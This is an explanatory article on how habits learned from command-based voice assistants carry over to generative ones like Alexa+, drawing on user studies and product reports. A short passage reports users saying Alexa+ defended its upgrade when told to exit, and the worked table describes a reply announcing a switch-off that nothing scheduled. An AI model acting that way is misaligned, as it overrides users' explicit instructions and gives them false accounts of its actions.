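# How expectations from command-based voice assistants shape, and sometimes mislead, users of generative AI

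## What a mental model is, and how the two kinds of assistant work

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is a program that takes spoken requests and answers them aloud or carries them out. For roughly a decade all three were command-based assistants, in which software matched what a person said to one item on a fixed list of functions (set a timer, play a song, switch on a lamp) and ran that function. Since about 2025 the companies have been moving to large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece after training on enormous amounts of it. The result is a generative assistant, which composes its own replies and may choose actions itself.

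Generative assistants reached people who already had habits from command-based ones. *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, a DeepLearning.AI news item on the 2025 launch of the generative Alexa+, reports that more than 600 million devices had Alexa and that their owners used it more for timers, sports scores and music than for shopping. Amazon planned to bring the new version to nearly every current Echo speaker. Many people therefore now use a different kind of assistant under the same name, often on the same device.

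### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and how. People use it to predict the system's behavior and decide what to do next. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), described such models as incomplete, unstable and lacking firm boundaries, so that people confuse similar devices. A model need not be accurate as long as it works well enough. Earlier experience with similar systems shapes it.

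Norman's best example is the pocket calculator. He watched experienced users think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three types of calculator. The simplest type needed clearing before each new problem, and clearing it fully took two presses of the CLEAR key. The other two types needed no clearing, but people cleared them anyway, often several times. Following one rule that was safe on every machine spared them from remembering which ones needed clearing. Norman thought this was sensible, since an extra press takes almost no effort.

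Psychologists call the use of old habits on a new system transfer, or negative transfer when it does harm. A plainer word for transfer is carry-over. In Norman's notation, *t* is a system, C(*t*) is an accurate description of it, and M(*t*) is a user's mental model of it. Ordinary error is a gap between M(*t*) and C(*t*). In carry-over, of which the CLEAR habit is a harmless example, someone predicts how a new system will behave using the M they built for an old one.

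How much a person needs to know about how a machine works depends on whether it is working properly. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models (knowing how to use a system) from structural models (also knowing how and why it works). In the study, 62 people used a music recommender over five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how the program picked songs. Those given the extra lesson understood the recommender better at both the start and the end. Neither group's average understanding score changed significantly in between, so days of ordinary use taught people little about how the recommender worked. The participants whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

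The distinction fits assistants well, even though a music recommender is quite different from a talking assistant and a human tutor gave the lessons. A functional model of Alexa is a set of phrases that work. If the maker replaces the underlying technology and the phrases still seem to work, nothing in the model would alert the user to the change. Contrary evidence does not always help either. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, cite an earlier study of a program that predicted whether office workers were free, in which users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the model they already had.

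In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) later described two gaps a user has to cross with the help of such a model. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions a machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine then does and the person's judgement of whether it is what they wanted. He divided the crossing into seven stages: the person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions, performs it, perceives the state of the system, interprets that state, and compares it with the goal.

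Norman's own refrigerator illustrates both gulfs. It had one control labelled "freezer" and one labelled "fresh food", but the two interacted, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle after any change. The labels misled him about what to do, and the delay kept him from seeing whether an adjustment had worked. Norman also argued that designers can convey a clear model of a specialised tool, such as a spreadsheet, more easily than one of a general-purpose tool, for which he called the task "complex, perhaps undoable". An assistant that will discuss anything and also control household devices is among the most general consumer products.

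### Partner models

People also form a mental model of a machine as a conversation partner. Researchers who study dialogue use the term "partner model" for a speaker's beliefs about how competent, human-like and flexible a dialogue partner is. Speakers start with a broad guess based on stereotypes and surface cues such as accent, then refine it through experience with a particular partner. These beliefs affect how people talk. In some experiments, speakers reused a partner's words more when they believed it was a computer, and even more when they believed the computer was a basic one, though other experiments found no such effect.

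Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, tried to find out what a partner model consists of. They had 21 people put the same nine questions to Siri, to Alexa and to a human researcher. The participants then wrote down words for the similarities and differences between the three, with an opposite for each word. This produced 246 distinct pairs, among them "spontaneous/pre-programmed". Existing questionnaires supplied another 155. The researchers cut the 401 pairs to 51 and asked people to rate the speech agent they used most on each pair, along a seven-point scale; 356 sets of answers were usable. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings which rise and fall together, left 23 pairs in three clusters:

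- competence and dependability, which accounted for 24% of the variation in the ratings
- human-likeness, 16%
- cognitive flexibility, later renamed communicative flexibility, 9%

About half of the variation lies outside all three.

Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023), in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, turned the clusters into a standard questionnaire. After tests on new samples they dropped five pairs, leaving 18: nine for competence and dependability, six for human-likeness and three for flexibility. Scores were fairly stable when the same people answered again 12 weeks later and four weeks after that. The flexibility items were the weakest. In the larger sample, their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a group move together, was only 0.47, compared with 0.88 for competence. Researchers usually want 0.7 or more. Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues (2024),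 in *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces*, tested translations on 185 German and 198 Japanese speakers. The overall structure fitted both groups about equally well, but the flexibility cluster did not carry over directly between the two cultures.

The instrument is weakest on flexibility, which is where the change of design ought to show. Its three flexibility items (flexible/inflexible, interpretive/literal and spontaneous/predetermined) come close to listing the ways a generative assistant differs from a command-based one. The people who supplied the original ratings were also thinking mostly of the pre-generative versions of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, so the instrument's three dimensions describe beliefs about the older design.

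### How a command-based assistant works

The first step is detecting the wake word. Apple has published an account of its "Hey Siri" detector, a small speech recognizer that runs all the time. The microphone delivers 16,000 samples a second. Software converts them into frames of about a hundredth of a second, and a neural network takes some twenty frames at once and computes the probability of each of about twenty classes of sound. A further stage adds up the scores for the right sounds in the right order. If the total exceeds a threshold, Siri starts. If it falls just short, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, so that a person who simply repeats the phrase gets through. Few users can have known why repeating it worked. A server later cancels the activation if the main recognizer transcribes the phrase as something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

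Next, a speech recognizer turns the rest of the recording into text, and the assistant has to match the text to a function. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon did this for Alexa's "skills", the add-on functions written by outside developers, which numbered more than 25,000 by November 2017. The developer defines intents, which correspond to functions in a program, and slots, which are the functions' parameters. A horoscope skill, for instance, has an intent called GetHoroscope with slots for the star sign and the date. The developer also supplies sample phrases. One part of Alexa's software compiles these phrases into a recognizer that is guaranteed to cover all of them, and Kumar and colleagues give predictability as the reason. A second, statistical part handles phrasings the developer did not foresee.

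The statistical part amounts to a choice from a finite list, with a way out. Let *u* be the utterance, C₁ to C_K the intents that the assistant supports, and *T* a threshold. *DROID* (2025), a paper on detecting requests that no intent covers, gives the rule in essentially this form:

$$
\hat{c}(u) =
\begin{cases}
\arg\max_i \; p(C_i \mid u) & \text{if } \max_i \; p(C_i \mid u) \ge T \\
\text{out of scope} & \text{otherwise}
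\end{cases}
$$

The assistant computes a probability for every intent and accepts the most probable one only if its probability reaches the threshold *T*. Otherwise it plays a fallback such as "I don't know how to help with that". A failure announced this way is a visible refusal. In a silent failure, the system presents a wrong answer or action as if it were right.

Command-based assistants did not always refuse visibly when they received a request they didn't support. They could run an unrelated function instead. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test with 150 intents and 1,200 requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The best classifier matched about 96% of the supported requests to the right intent. No method caught more than 66% of the unsupported ones, and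 reaching that figure took extra training examples. With the threshold rule and the standard training set, the best result was 52%. The unsupported requests that were missed went to functions that had nothing to do with them. These were benchmark classifiers, one of them from Google's developer platform, and the shipped versions of Siri and Alexa may have done better or worse. Such errors were presumably easy to notice, since someone who asks about a football team and gets a bank balance knows at once that something went wrong.

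Once the assistant has chosen an intent, it fills the intent's slots. If a required slot is empty, it asks the user for the value. In examples from Kumar and colleagues, the assistant responds to a request for a cab by asking for the destination, and when the person answers "Portland", it checks that they mean Portland, Oregon. Alexa then sends the intent and slots as a structured request to the developer's program, which runs the function and sends back text for a synthetic voice to read. That text is typically a template, a sentence the developer wrote in advance with gaps for the slot values.

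### How a generative assistant works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$
p(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}
$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. When the temperature, τ, is low, the software almost always draws the top-scoring token; when it is higher, the other tokens have more of a chance. The same request can therefore produce different wording on different occasions, and sometimes a different action. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, but small changes in how the person phrases the request can still change the result, because they change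 the input to every later step.

Unlike the rule for intents, the formula has no second line to cover "none of these." The command-based assistant makes one choice from a list of perhaps a few hundred functions, and its program has a branch for requests that match none of them. The language model makes a long series of choices from many thousands of tokens, and some token always comes next. It can refuse, but "I can't do that" is also a string of tokens, which appears when training and instructions have made it probable. Developers put a lot of work into making it probable in the right places. The probabilities are for which text comes next, and they don't directly measure whether the finished sentence is true.

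Besides the user's latest sentence, the input normally includes instructions from the maker that the user never sees, the earlier conversation, stored facts about the user, and descriptions of the available tools. Amazon (2025, updated July 2026) gives the example of a family dinner, where Alexa+ can use a stored note that the daughter is vegetarian. This is convenient, but it also means that the same words may reach the model with different accompanying information on Monday and on Friday.

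To act on the world, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Other software executes the request and puts the result back into the model's input, and the model then composes a reply. A tool call looks much like an intent with its slots filled, but it comes about differently. The model may write several calls in a row, adjust the second based on the first, fill in a plausible value for a missing argument where the older design would have asked the user for it, or reply without making a call.

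### Products on sale mix the two

Hardly anyone uses a pure example of the newer design at home. Alexa+ is built on language models, but Amazon says they act through "experts", which are groups of systems, programming interfaces and instructions that each handle one type of task, such as controlling lights or booking a table. According to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, a router also picks the most suitable model for each request. According to the same item, Android phones that had Google's Gemini model in place of Google Assistant in early 2025 still used the old Assistant for some tasks. Gemini for Home, Google's replacement for Assistant on household speakers, must also send fixed commands to lamps and thermostats, however it is built, because controlling them is part of its job.

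Siri has now made the same change. In June, Apple (2026) announced a version "rebuilt from the ground up" on its own Foundation Models, which run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Accounts of Google's part in it conflict. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) says that Siri routes some requests to a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, a figure that goes back to Bloomberg's reporting. MacRumors reports that Apple used the technology behind Gemini to develop its own models. Saleem's *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google’s Gemini* says that Apple distilled them from Gemini (trained them on its outputs) and coordinates them with an "orchestrator". The two companies gave no technical details when they announced their partnership, as *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* points out. Nobody disputes that language models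 are now central to Siri. Apple has been less explicit about tool calls. Its *What’s new in iOS 27* describes tools that a model can call directly, but these are part of the framework for outside developers, which may not match Siri's internals.

Other hybrids work the other way, with fixed rules checking a model's output. Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *Speaking to the Edge* (2026), describes a home assistant in which a language model drafts the device commands and a deterministic program validates them. With all these hybrids, one request may be handled as predictably as it would be by a command-based assistant and the next may not, and users can't tell from the voice which path a request took.

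### One request through both designs

The table shows how a simple version of each design handles the request "turn on the fan for two hours" and where the outcome can vary or go wrong. It is a worked example, not a log from a real device.

| Stage | Command-based assistant | Generative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | The score misses the threshold and nothing happens, or some other phrase clears it | The same, if the product uses a wake word |
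| Speech to text | "Fan" comes out as "van", and the classifier works on the wrong sentence | The same slip can occur; the model may recover "fan" from context or may build on the error |
| Interpretation | One intent wins, perhaps "switch on device", perhaps "set timer"; below the threshold, a refusal | The model writes one or more tool calls, and the set may differ from one occasion to the next |
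| Details | With two fans in the house, a prompt asks which; if the intent has no slot for a duration, "two hours" drops out | The model takes the fan from earlier conversation, asks, or guesses |
| Action | The function runs or returns an error | The job may need one call now and another to switch off later; the second may be missing or carry the wrong time |
| Reply | A template with the slot values filled in | A fresh sentence, which may mention a switch-off that no software has scheduled |

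The phrase "for two hours" causes most of the trouble. Suppose the command-based assistant assigns a probability of 0.74 to "switch on device" and 0.19 to "set timer", with a threshold of 0.6. It chooses the first intent. If its developer provided a duration slot for that intent, the assistant can handle the whole request. If not, it says "OK" and starts the fan, which runs all night. The old design has failed silently, but the same words will most likely fail in the same way the next day, so after one cold morning the owner knows that this assistant can't handle durations.

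The generative assistant is a large improvement in that it is more likely to grasp the whole request, however loosely the person phrases it, but its failures are harder to learn from. It may schedule the switch-off on Monday and omit it on Thursday, and reply just as confidently both times. In Norman's terms, the gulf of execution has narrowed, since almost any wording will do, but the gulf of evaluation may have widened. A person can hear the fan start, but the evidence of whether it will stop comes late, as with the temperature in Norman's refrigerator, and by then the person has gone to bed.

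The question for users is therefore which lessons that were true of the first design are false of the second. Someone who has used a command-based assistant for ten years could reasonably have learned that the same words bring the same result, or that "OK, two hours" means a timer has been set. Comparing the designs can show where such lessons would now mislead, but only studies of people can show whether users hold them and apply them to the new system. Such studies are also needed to show whether the more common error is asking for too little because of functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the familiar uses of a tool. Because very few studies have followed the same users from one kind of assistant to the other, much of the case that expectations carry over has to be inferred from separate findings about each kind.

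## What people learned from Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

Apple launched Siri in 2011. Within a few years researchers were interviewing its users, and later they put speakers and recorders in people's homes. Much of this work set out to explain why people used voice assistants so little, and hardly any of it asked directly what they had learned. But their habits and complaints point to six rules that a regular user of a command-based assistant had good reason to pick up:

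- There is a fixed menu. Users' habits fit this rule, although many were unsure what the menu contained.
- Wording decides success. Users say so themselves in almost every study.
- Each command stands alone. Users reported this too, usually as a complaint.
- The assistant remembers little. Some users said so, while others went on expecting a memory.
- The user starts everything. This is an inference from how the products worked.
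- The assistant says when it has failed. This is also an inference, and the weakest of the six.

### Learning the right words

In the winter of 2014–15, Luger and Sellen (*Like Having a Really Bad PA*, 2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, most of them British. Ten used Siri, five Google Now (the forerunner of Google Assistant) and one Microsoft's Cortana; two people used more than one. They tended to start with an ordinary question, such as whether to take an umbrella, and then shorten it until the phone gave them what they wanted. All 14 described simplifying their language in some way. The most common tactics were to use only keywords, avoid colloquial phrases, speak more slowly and change accent. One woman had concluded that the word "weather" was enough, because Siri searched for keywords and ignored the other words. Her explanation was roughly right for software that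 matches speech to a list of intents.

People who had mostly given up on Siri also described having to word requests carefully and specifically. *What can I help you with?* (Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 20 people from a university community tried six tasks with Siri, including texting a contact and finding a recipe, and met in small groups the next day. More than half were not current users. One described having to plan the sentence before speaking, because Siri treated a pause as the end of the request. "It's commands," said another, who found that they had to be as specific as possible. Mozilla reports an interview with a man whose kitchen speaker would not respond to "turn the light off" until he specified the kitchen light.

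Some people insisted on fixed command wording even when the assistant understood other phrasing. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded Alexa use in 15 homes for a month. In one home, a participant asked for "a 10-minute warning" and Alexa started a timer. The participant's spouse, talking over Alexa's reply, insisted that the correct form was "timer for 10 minutes". The participant tried again with that wording, and Alexa started a second timer.

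People can learn that wording matters without learning which words work. Of the 88 failed exchanges about reminders that Mahmood and colleagues examined, 69 happened while someone was trying to silence a ringing reminder. People often said "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa typically responded only to set phrases such as "Stop" or "Cancel". *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from older couples and families who tried a medication assistant on Google Home. One care partner described learning how to "speak google". Another was confident they could make the assistant work once they knew "the right words and timings".

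### Settling for a few jobs

Most of Luger and Sellen's participants settled their expectations of an assistant after between two and six failures at an important task. One woman gave Siri the benefit of the doubt at first, then decided it was "always going to be rubbish". People kept using their assistants for the weather, reminders, alarms, directions and lists. Many would not use them to place calls for fear of ringing the wrong person, and one man gave up on booking cinema tickets after several attempts.

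All 14 users checked the screen when they asked for anything complex. For a simple job such as setting an alarm, they trusted the spoken confirmation alone after a run of successes, unless the alarm was important. This seems sensible, since it takes into account both the assistant's record on that task and how much a mistake would matter. Cowan's less committed users were warier. One said they would probably check that an alarm had been set, and that this defeated the purpose of having Siri.

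These habits fit a belief in a fixed menu, but later interviews suggest that some users thought Alexa had functions they hadn't found. In 2021 and 2022, Long and Chilton interviewed 15 Alexa users with an average of 4.2 years' experience for *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023). Six preferred to use Alexa for simple tasks, and one of them kept to the same five or six functions. But nine had trouble finding out what else it could do, and five felt they were not using it to its full capacity.

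Over years of use, those five had each learned a small set of functions. They were right that Alexa could do more, since it had thousands of add-on skills they had never tried. But Long and Chilton think they were wrong to assume that the basic functions hid something much more sophisticated, such as a real personal assistant or a good conversationalist. Some blamed themselves for failing to reach it.

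People could do more with these assistants if they put in the effort. Graham, one of two "serious" users among the 14 people in Luger and Sellen's study, read about Siri's functions online and tested them himself. He told Siri who his parents were so that it could find their addresses in his contacts and remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Most people made no such effort, and half of the 14 said outright that they did not know what their assistant could do.

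### Starting from scratch each time

Command-based assistants also gave people little reason to treat a series of requests as a conversation. When one of Luger and Sellen's 14 participants asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Most of the participants said their assistant carried no understanding over from one request to the next, even when the requests came close together. One of Cowan's participants said that Siri was not a real person and did not remember what people told it.

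The same limits show up in logs from a team that has studied voice assistants for older adults for more than eight years. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the team's trials of Google Home with 26 pairs, each made up of an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. The team logged 9,328 interactions over three successive ten-week deployments. The speaker kept no lasting memory of its users. When someone mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, it replied, "I don't know how to help with that". Care partners tended to take over the commands themselves, because that was easier than teaching the rigid phrases to someone with memory problems.

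The total of 9,328 interactions includes every failed attempt. The team at first treated a high count as success, as earlier research on smart speakers had done, but the interviews showed that some of the heaviest users were unhappy. Someone who asked four times before getting a reminder right would have looked four times as engaged as someone who managed it at once.

Seven pairs also took part in a 20-week sub-study in which the speaker asked, at agreed times, whether the person had taken their medication. Zubatiy and colleagues report that about 38% of the interactions arose from misalignments between people and the assistant. The figure comes from Mathur and colleagues, who reviewed 844 logged exchanges and marked 324 as breakdowns. They defined a breakdown as a response that did not match what the person expected, so the 38% measures unmet expectations more than malfunctions.

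Memory was the most common source of trouble. In 220 of the 324 breakdowns, people expected the assistant to recall something from earlier exchanges, such as whether a husband had taken his pills that morning. In 139 breakdowns, including some of the same ones, people wanted an explanation, such as why the speaker was asking now. One care partner asked for a daily follow-up reminder, but it came only on the day of the request. Another participant compared the experience to "talking to someone new every day".

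So these users had noticed that the assistant lacked memory, but they kept asking questions that required it. This may be partly because a household coping with memory problems has an unusually strong reason to want an assistant that keeps track.

### Who speaks first

In the main Google Home trials, the device spoke only in reply to a command or when a preset alarm or reminder went off. Zubatiy and colleagues call this the status quo mental model for commercial assistants. The product did work this way, but they offer little evidence that users themselves held this model.

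The team is now placing Echo Dots, Amazon's small speakers, in the apartments of older adults who live independently within an assisted-living community. Residents can still use Alexa's ordinary functions, but for the study they mainly talk to Robin, a custom Alexa skill that runs on a language model in a secure university system. Twice a day, at times the resident chooses, Robin starts a conversation, which may cover the weather, reminders or community activities. At one set-up session, a participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" The question may reflect experience with giving commands, but anyone setting up a new device might ask it.

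Conversations with Robin can last more than five minutes and include dozens of turns, whereas the earlier trials typically recorded single commands. People also expect more than they did. A former English teacher complained that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a brand of study guide. The team used to see people struggle to phrase commands, but now sees ungrounded expectations and confusion about the timing of the check-ins. Interaction counts are also even less informative than before, because a resident who listens to a check-in and has nothing to add leaves no reply in the log.

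The project is at an early stage, and its participants did not take part in the Google Home trials, so it cannot show how the same users change when the assistant changes.

### How failures showed

The idea that a command-based assistant tells users when it has failed is based mainly on its fallback reply, some version of "Sorry, I don't know that one". Recordings made by Mahmood and colleagues can be used to check how common these replies were. They put an Echo Dot in each of 15 homes, with 19 participants in total, about half of whom had never used a voice assistant. A device built for the study started recording when the speaker's blue light came on and continued for ten seconds after it went off. It captured people's immediate reactions and errors that ordinary usage logs miss.

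Of 2,552 exchanges, each consisting of one request and one response, 632 (about 25%) contained an error. With a few of the researchers' categories merged, the errors were as follows:

| What happened | Errors | Share of errors | Next attempt worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa heard the request correctly but gave a wrong answer or did the wrong thing | 204 | 32% | 27% |
| Alexa heard it correctly and said that it could not help | 145 | 23% | 12% |
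| Alexa heard it correctly and did not respond | 57 | 9% | 18% |
| Alexa did not pick up the request | 69 | 11% | 36% |
| Alexa misheard, caught only part, cut in or woke by mistake | 85 | 13% | 28% |
| The user said the wrong wake word or broke off | 72 | 11% | 39% |

Fewer than a quarter of the errors were clear refusals. Wrong answers and actions were more common, though the distinction isn't exact because the researchers also classified some "Sorry, I don't know that" replies as misunderstood intent. Many failures were obvious. For example, a man who asked about Joe Biden's family heard a description of the Mayaro virus. In about 80% of breakdowns, participants commented on the error or tried again, which showed they had noticed it. The other 20% may include errors that nobody noticed and errors that nobody bothered to fix.

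Failures were usually easy to spot, whether or not the assistant announced them. But Cowan's participants sometimes got a weather forecast for the wrong period or directions to the wrong place, and a person could easily act on either.

Spotting an error was easier than fixing it. Researchers call what a user does after a failed exchange "repair", and the most common repair in Mahmood and colleagues' recordings was to repeat the request. The next attempt resolved about 25% of the errors. That figure understates people's success because it counts each failed retry as a new error. Grouping each original problem with its retries gives 346 problems, of which people eventually solved 160 (46%), 107 of them on the first retry. In 108 cases they did not try again. Retrying helped least after a visible refusal, presumably because the function often did not exist.

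Over four weeks of practice, the weekly error rate stayed between 20% and 30%, and people became no better at fixing errors. These results may understate what they learned, since a new feature in the third week encouraged them to experiment.

Long-time users had misconceptions too. One woman who had owned several smart speakers for years tried to control lamps that were not connected to anything. She also used to tell Alexa to stop talking after it had already finished. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that trial and error reinforces whatever seems to work, even if the belief behind it is wrong. That is plausible, but their evidence about long-time users consists of individual cases like this one, and they give no separate error rate for that group.

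In the third week, participants could start using a skill that connected Alexa to ChatGPT. Only a few tried it, and some found it too cumbersome to open a skill first. About 69% of the 64 requests made through the skill succeeded, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Most of the errors came from the connection between the two systems. Although a language model was answering her questions, one woman still needed an Alexa command to end a session. She said "nothing else, thank you" and then "No, nothing", but the skill carried on until she said "Alexa, stop".

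### High expectations that lasted

Learning to speak in keywords did not seem to lower expectations of an assistant's intelligence among users with little technical knowledge. Luger and Sellen found that these users began with the highest expectations, treating the assistant much as they would a person. Almost everyone started by playing with it, and its scripted jokes made it seem cleverer than it was. One woman swore that Siri had answered her sarcasm in a sarcastic tone. The less technical users got better at operating the assistant but still misunderstood what it was, which is the gap between functional and structural models that Kulesza and colleagues describe.

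Users with technical knowledge expected less, forgave more and tended to blame the technology for failures, while the others were more likely to blame themselves. Attitudes also differed by product. Google Now users regarded it as a voice search tool, and none of them called it "he" or "she". These contrasts are suggestive at best, because the study had only 14 participants, nine of them men, and most used Siri. Cowan and colleagues also found that Siri's human-like voice and manner led users to compare it with a human assistant, which mostly drew attention to what Siri could not do.

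Not everyone limited themselves to timers and weather. *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues* (Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken, 2025) reports a survey of 803 regular users in Germany, conducted in August and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents rated how often they asked their assistant six kinds of question, from 1 (very seldom or never) to 7 (daily). Questions about everyday matters such as weather and traffic averaged 5.1. Requests for help with a decision, such as the pros and cons of electric cars, had the lowest average, 3.5.

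Users varied widely around these averages. The researchers used latent profile analysis, which groups people by similar patterns of answers, and chose to divide the sample into five groups. The largest, with 34.2% of the sample, averaged 5.6 for help with decisions. Its members were also the most inclined to see the assistant as a person, averaging 5.9 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.2 for the whole sample. Two other groups, together about 31%, rarely asked for help with decisions, and a further 12% hardly asked any of the six kinds of question.

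Greussing and colleagues also asked what people wanted from an assistant that answers questions about climate change, COVID-19 or politics. Respondents rated the importance of impartial interpretation, practical support and naming sources at 5.3 out of 7, and of saying what is unknown or uncertain at 5.2. Being able to have a dialogue came last at 4.4. These priorities resemble what audiences ask of journalists, which is a high standard for a device that many owners used mainly to set kitchen timers.

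A third of regular users is too large a group to dismiss, but the survey relies on people's own estimates. The same group scored high on nearly everything, perhaps partly because they tend to tick high numbers. The answers also cover only how often people asked and what they considered important, so they don't show how good people thought the replies were or how often they acted on them.

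## How old expectations carry over to generative AI

Habits learned on Siri or Alexa can still work on a generative assistant. Someone used to saying "timer for ten minutes" will normally get a timer from Alexa+ too. To show that a carried-over habit does harm, which is called negative transfer, researchers need to compare people who have the habit with people who never had it.

### Functional fixedness

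Past experience can also stop people from trying something. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this with the candle problem, in which people get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Many people miss this because they see the box only as something that holds tacks. Duncker called this effect functional fixedness.

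Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) argue in *Trapped by Expectations* that ChatGPT users who are used to simpler tools may never try the things a language model does best. Similarly, an Alexa+ owner might only ever use it to set timers, even though it can also give capable advice.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because people attempting the candle problem can see the box and already know that a flat, sturdy object can support a candle, while nobody can see what a speaker is able to do. An owner who never asks Alexa+ to compare two insurance policies may be stuck in an old way of seeing it, may never have heard that it can do this, or may just want a timer. Only the first of these is functional fixedness, but all three look the same in a usage log. Liu and colleagues also point out that a fixed approach can save time and effort on routine tasks.

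At least three things could lead users to carry old expectations over to a generative assistant: a familiar name, voice and device; habits of phrasing; and a general idea of what an "assistant" is.

### The same name on the same speaker

Amazon decided early on that Alexa+ would replace Alexa rather than become a separate product. In Ulanoff's 2025 interview, *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+*, Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, said that the company's hundreds of millions of customers were "not starting from zero". He added that Alexa+ would feel different to anyone who had used the same product for ten years. Dan Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, says in Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) that there is only one wake word because customers can't keep track of the second one that some rival products need for newer abilities.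 A single wake word is convenient, but with two, people would at least have known which kind of system they were talking to.

Many customers then got the new system without asking for it. On 30 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints about forced upgrades, and the story spread in January. VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates* (2026) quotes the notice that members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, received on their Echo devices. According to the notice, Amazon would update the devices registered to the account, which "won't require any action from you", and users could return to the old version by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

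*Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Amazon switched some Prime members to Alexa+, and that many of those who complained on Reddit had noticed only when Alexa's voice or answers seemed different. VICE describes a notice that arrived before the update, whereas Ticong describes one that appeared afterwards. Either way, other people in a household can easily miss a notice on one device.

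Alexa's name, wake word and speaker stayed the same, while its voice and manner changed. The new voice was a sign that something had changed, but it gave users little indication of what, because the old system could have sounded just as chatty with longer scripts.

Many of the complaints concerned tasks the older assistant already handled. Some people reported slow responses and trouble with simple requests such as playing Christmas songs. PiunikaWeb mentions add-on skills that stopped working, smart-home routines that needed fixing, and the loss of a feature that read Kindle books aloud, which some people relied on for accessibility. People can reasonably expect a speaker that updates itself to keep doing what it did the day before, so it would be unfair to treat these complaints as users' mistakes.

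One complaint comes closer to showing a clash between the command-based and generative designs. Some Reddit users reported that the command for leaving Alexa+ had failed, and a handful said that Alexa+ had responded by explaining or defending the upgrade's benefits. They had used the exact phrase Amazon gave them, which was the surest way to get a result from a command-based assistant. If the reports are right, the new system sometimes treated a command as a topic of conversation. People who are happy with an upgrade rarely post about it, so the threads can't show how common this was.

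In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German columnist describes giving up on Alexa+ after a week. He had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and alarms, add to a shopping list and play the radio, and he suspects that many people bought it as a remote control for the home. He complains that Amazon spoiled what had worked by making Alexa smarter. He judges a generative assistant by the standards of a command-based one. He seems to know that it can do more, but he wanted lights and timers that worked.

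By contrast, when Amazon (2026) opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States, it reported that customers had moved on from "simple, formulaic requests" to more complex ones and were interacting with the assistant more than twice as much. If these customers are typical, functional fixedness can't be holding people back much. But the figures come from an early-access program that millions of people had asked to join, and enthusiasts are the least likely to use an assistant only for timers. As in the Google Home trials, more interactions also need not mean happier users.

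The Prime members whom Amazon switched automatically would make a much better sample, because they didn't volunteer. Amazon presumably has records of what these households asked for before and after the switch. Comparing them with households that had never owned an Echo would provide strong evidence of how much the old habits matter, but the announcement doesn't include that comparison.

### Habits of phrasing

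The habits of speaking in keywords and treating each request as separate often do no harm with a generative assistant. A language model can easily interpret "Kitchen light off", and a person who always names the room makes their requests less ambiguous.

Expectations carried over from voice assistants matter more when a request depends on details. Suppose someone wants ideas for two days in Vienna with a father who is 80, walks with a stick and hates museums. An experienced user of the old Alexa would probably have shortened this to "things to do in Vienna". A language model given only those words will produce a fluent but generic list, and the user won't be able to tell from the reply that the longer request would have worked better. This example is based on how the models work, not on a finding about what users do.

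The habit of treating each request as separate causes a similar problem. Amazon's help page *Conversations with Alexa+* says that people can follow up without repeating the wake word, and that Alexa asks for details when it doesn't understand. If someone asks for help planning a summer trip, Alexa might ask how many days they will be away. Someone who has spent years starting over after every misunderstanding might take that question for another failure and give up, although the old Alexa sometimes asked for missing details too.

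### The general idea of an assistant

People may also apply a general idea of an "assistant" to products that have a different name and no voice. Someone who knows only Siri and Alexa may expect an assistant to run small errands and look up facts, and so might not think to ask ChatGPT what is wrong with a plan.

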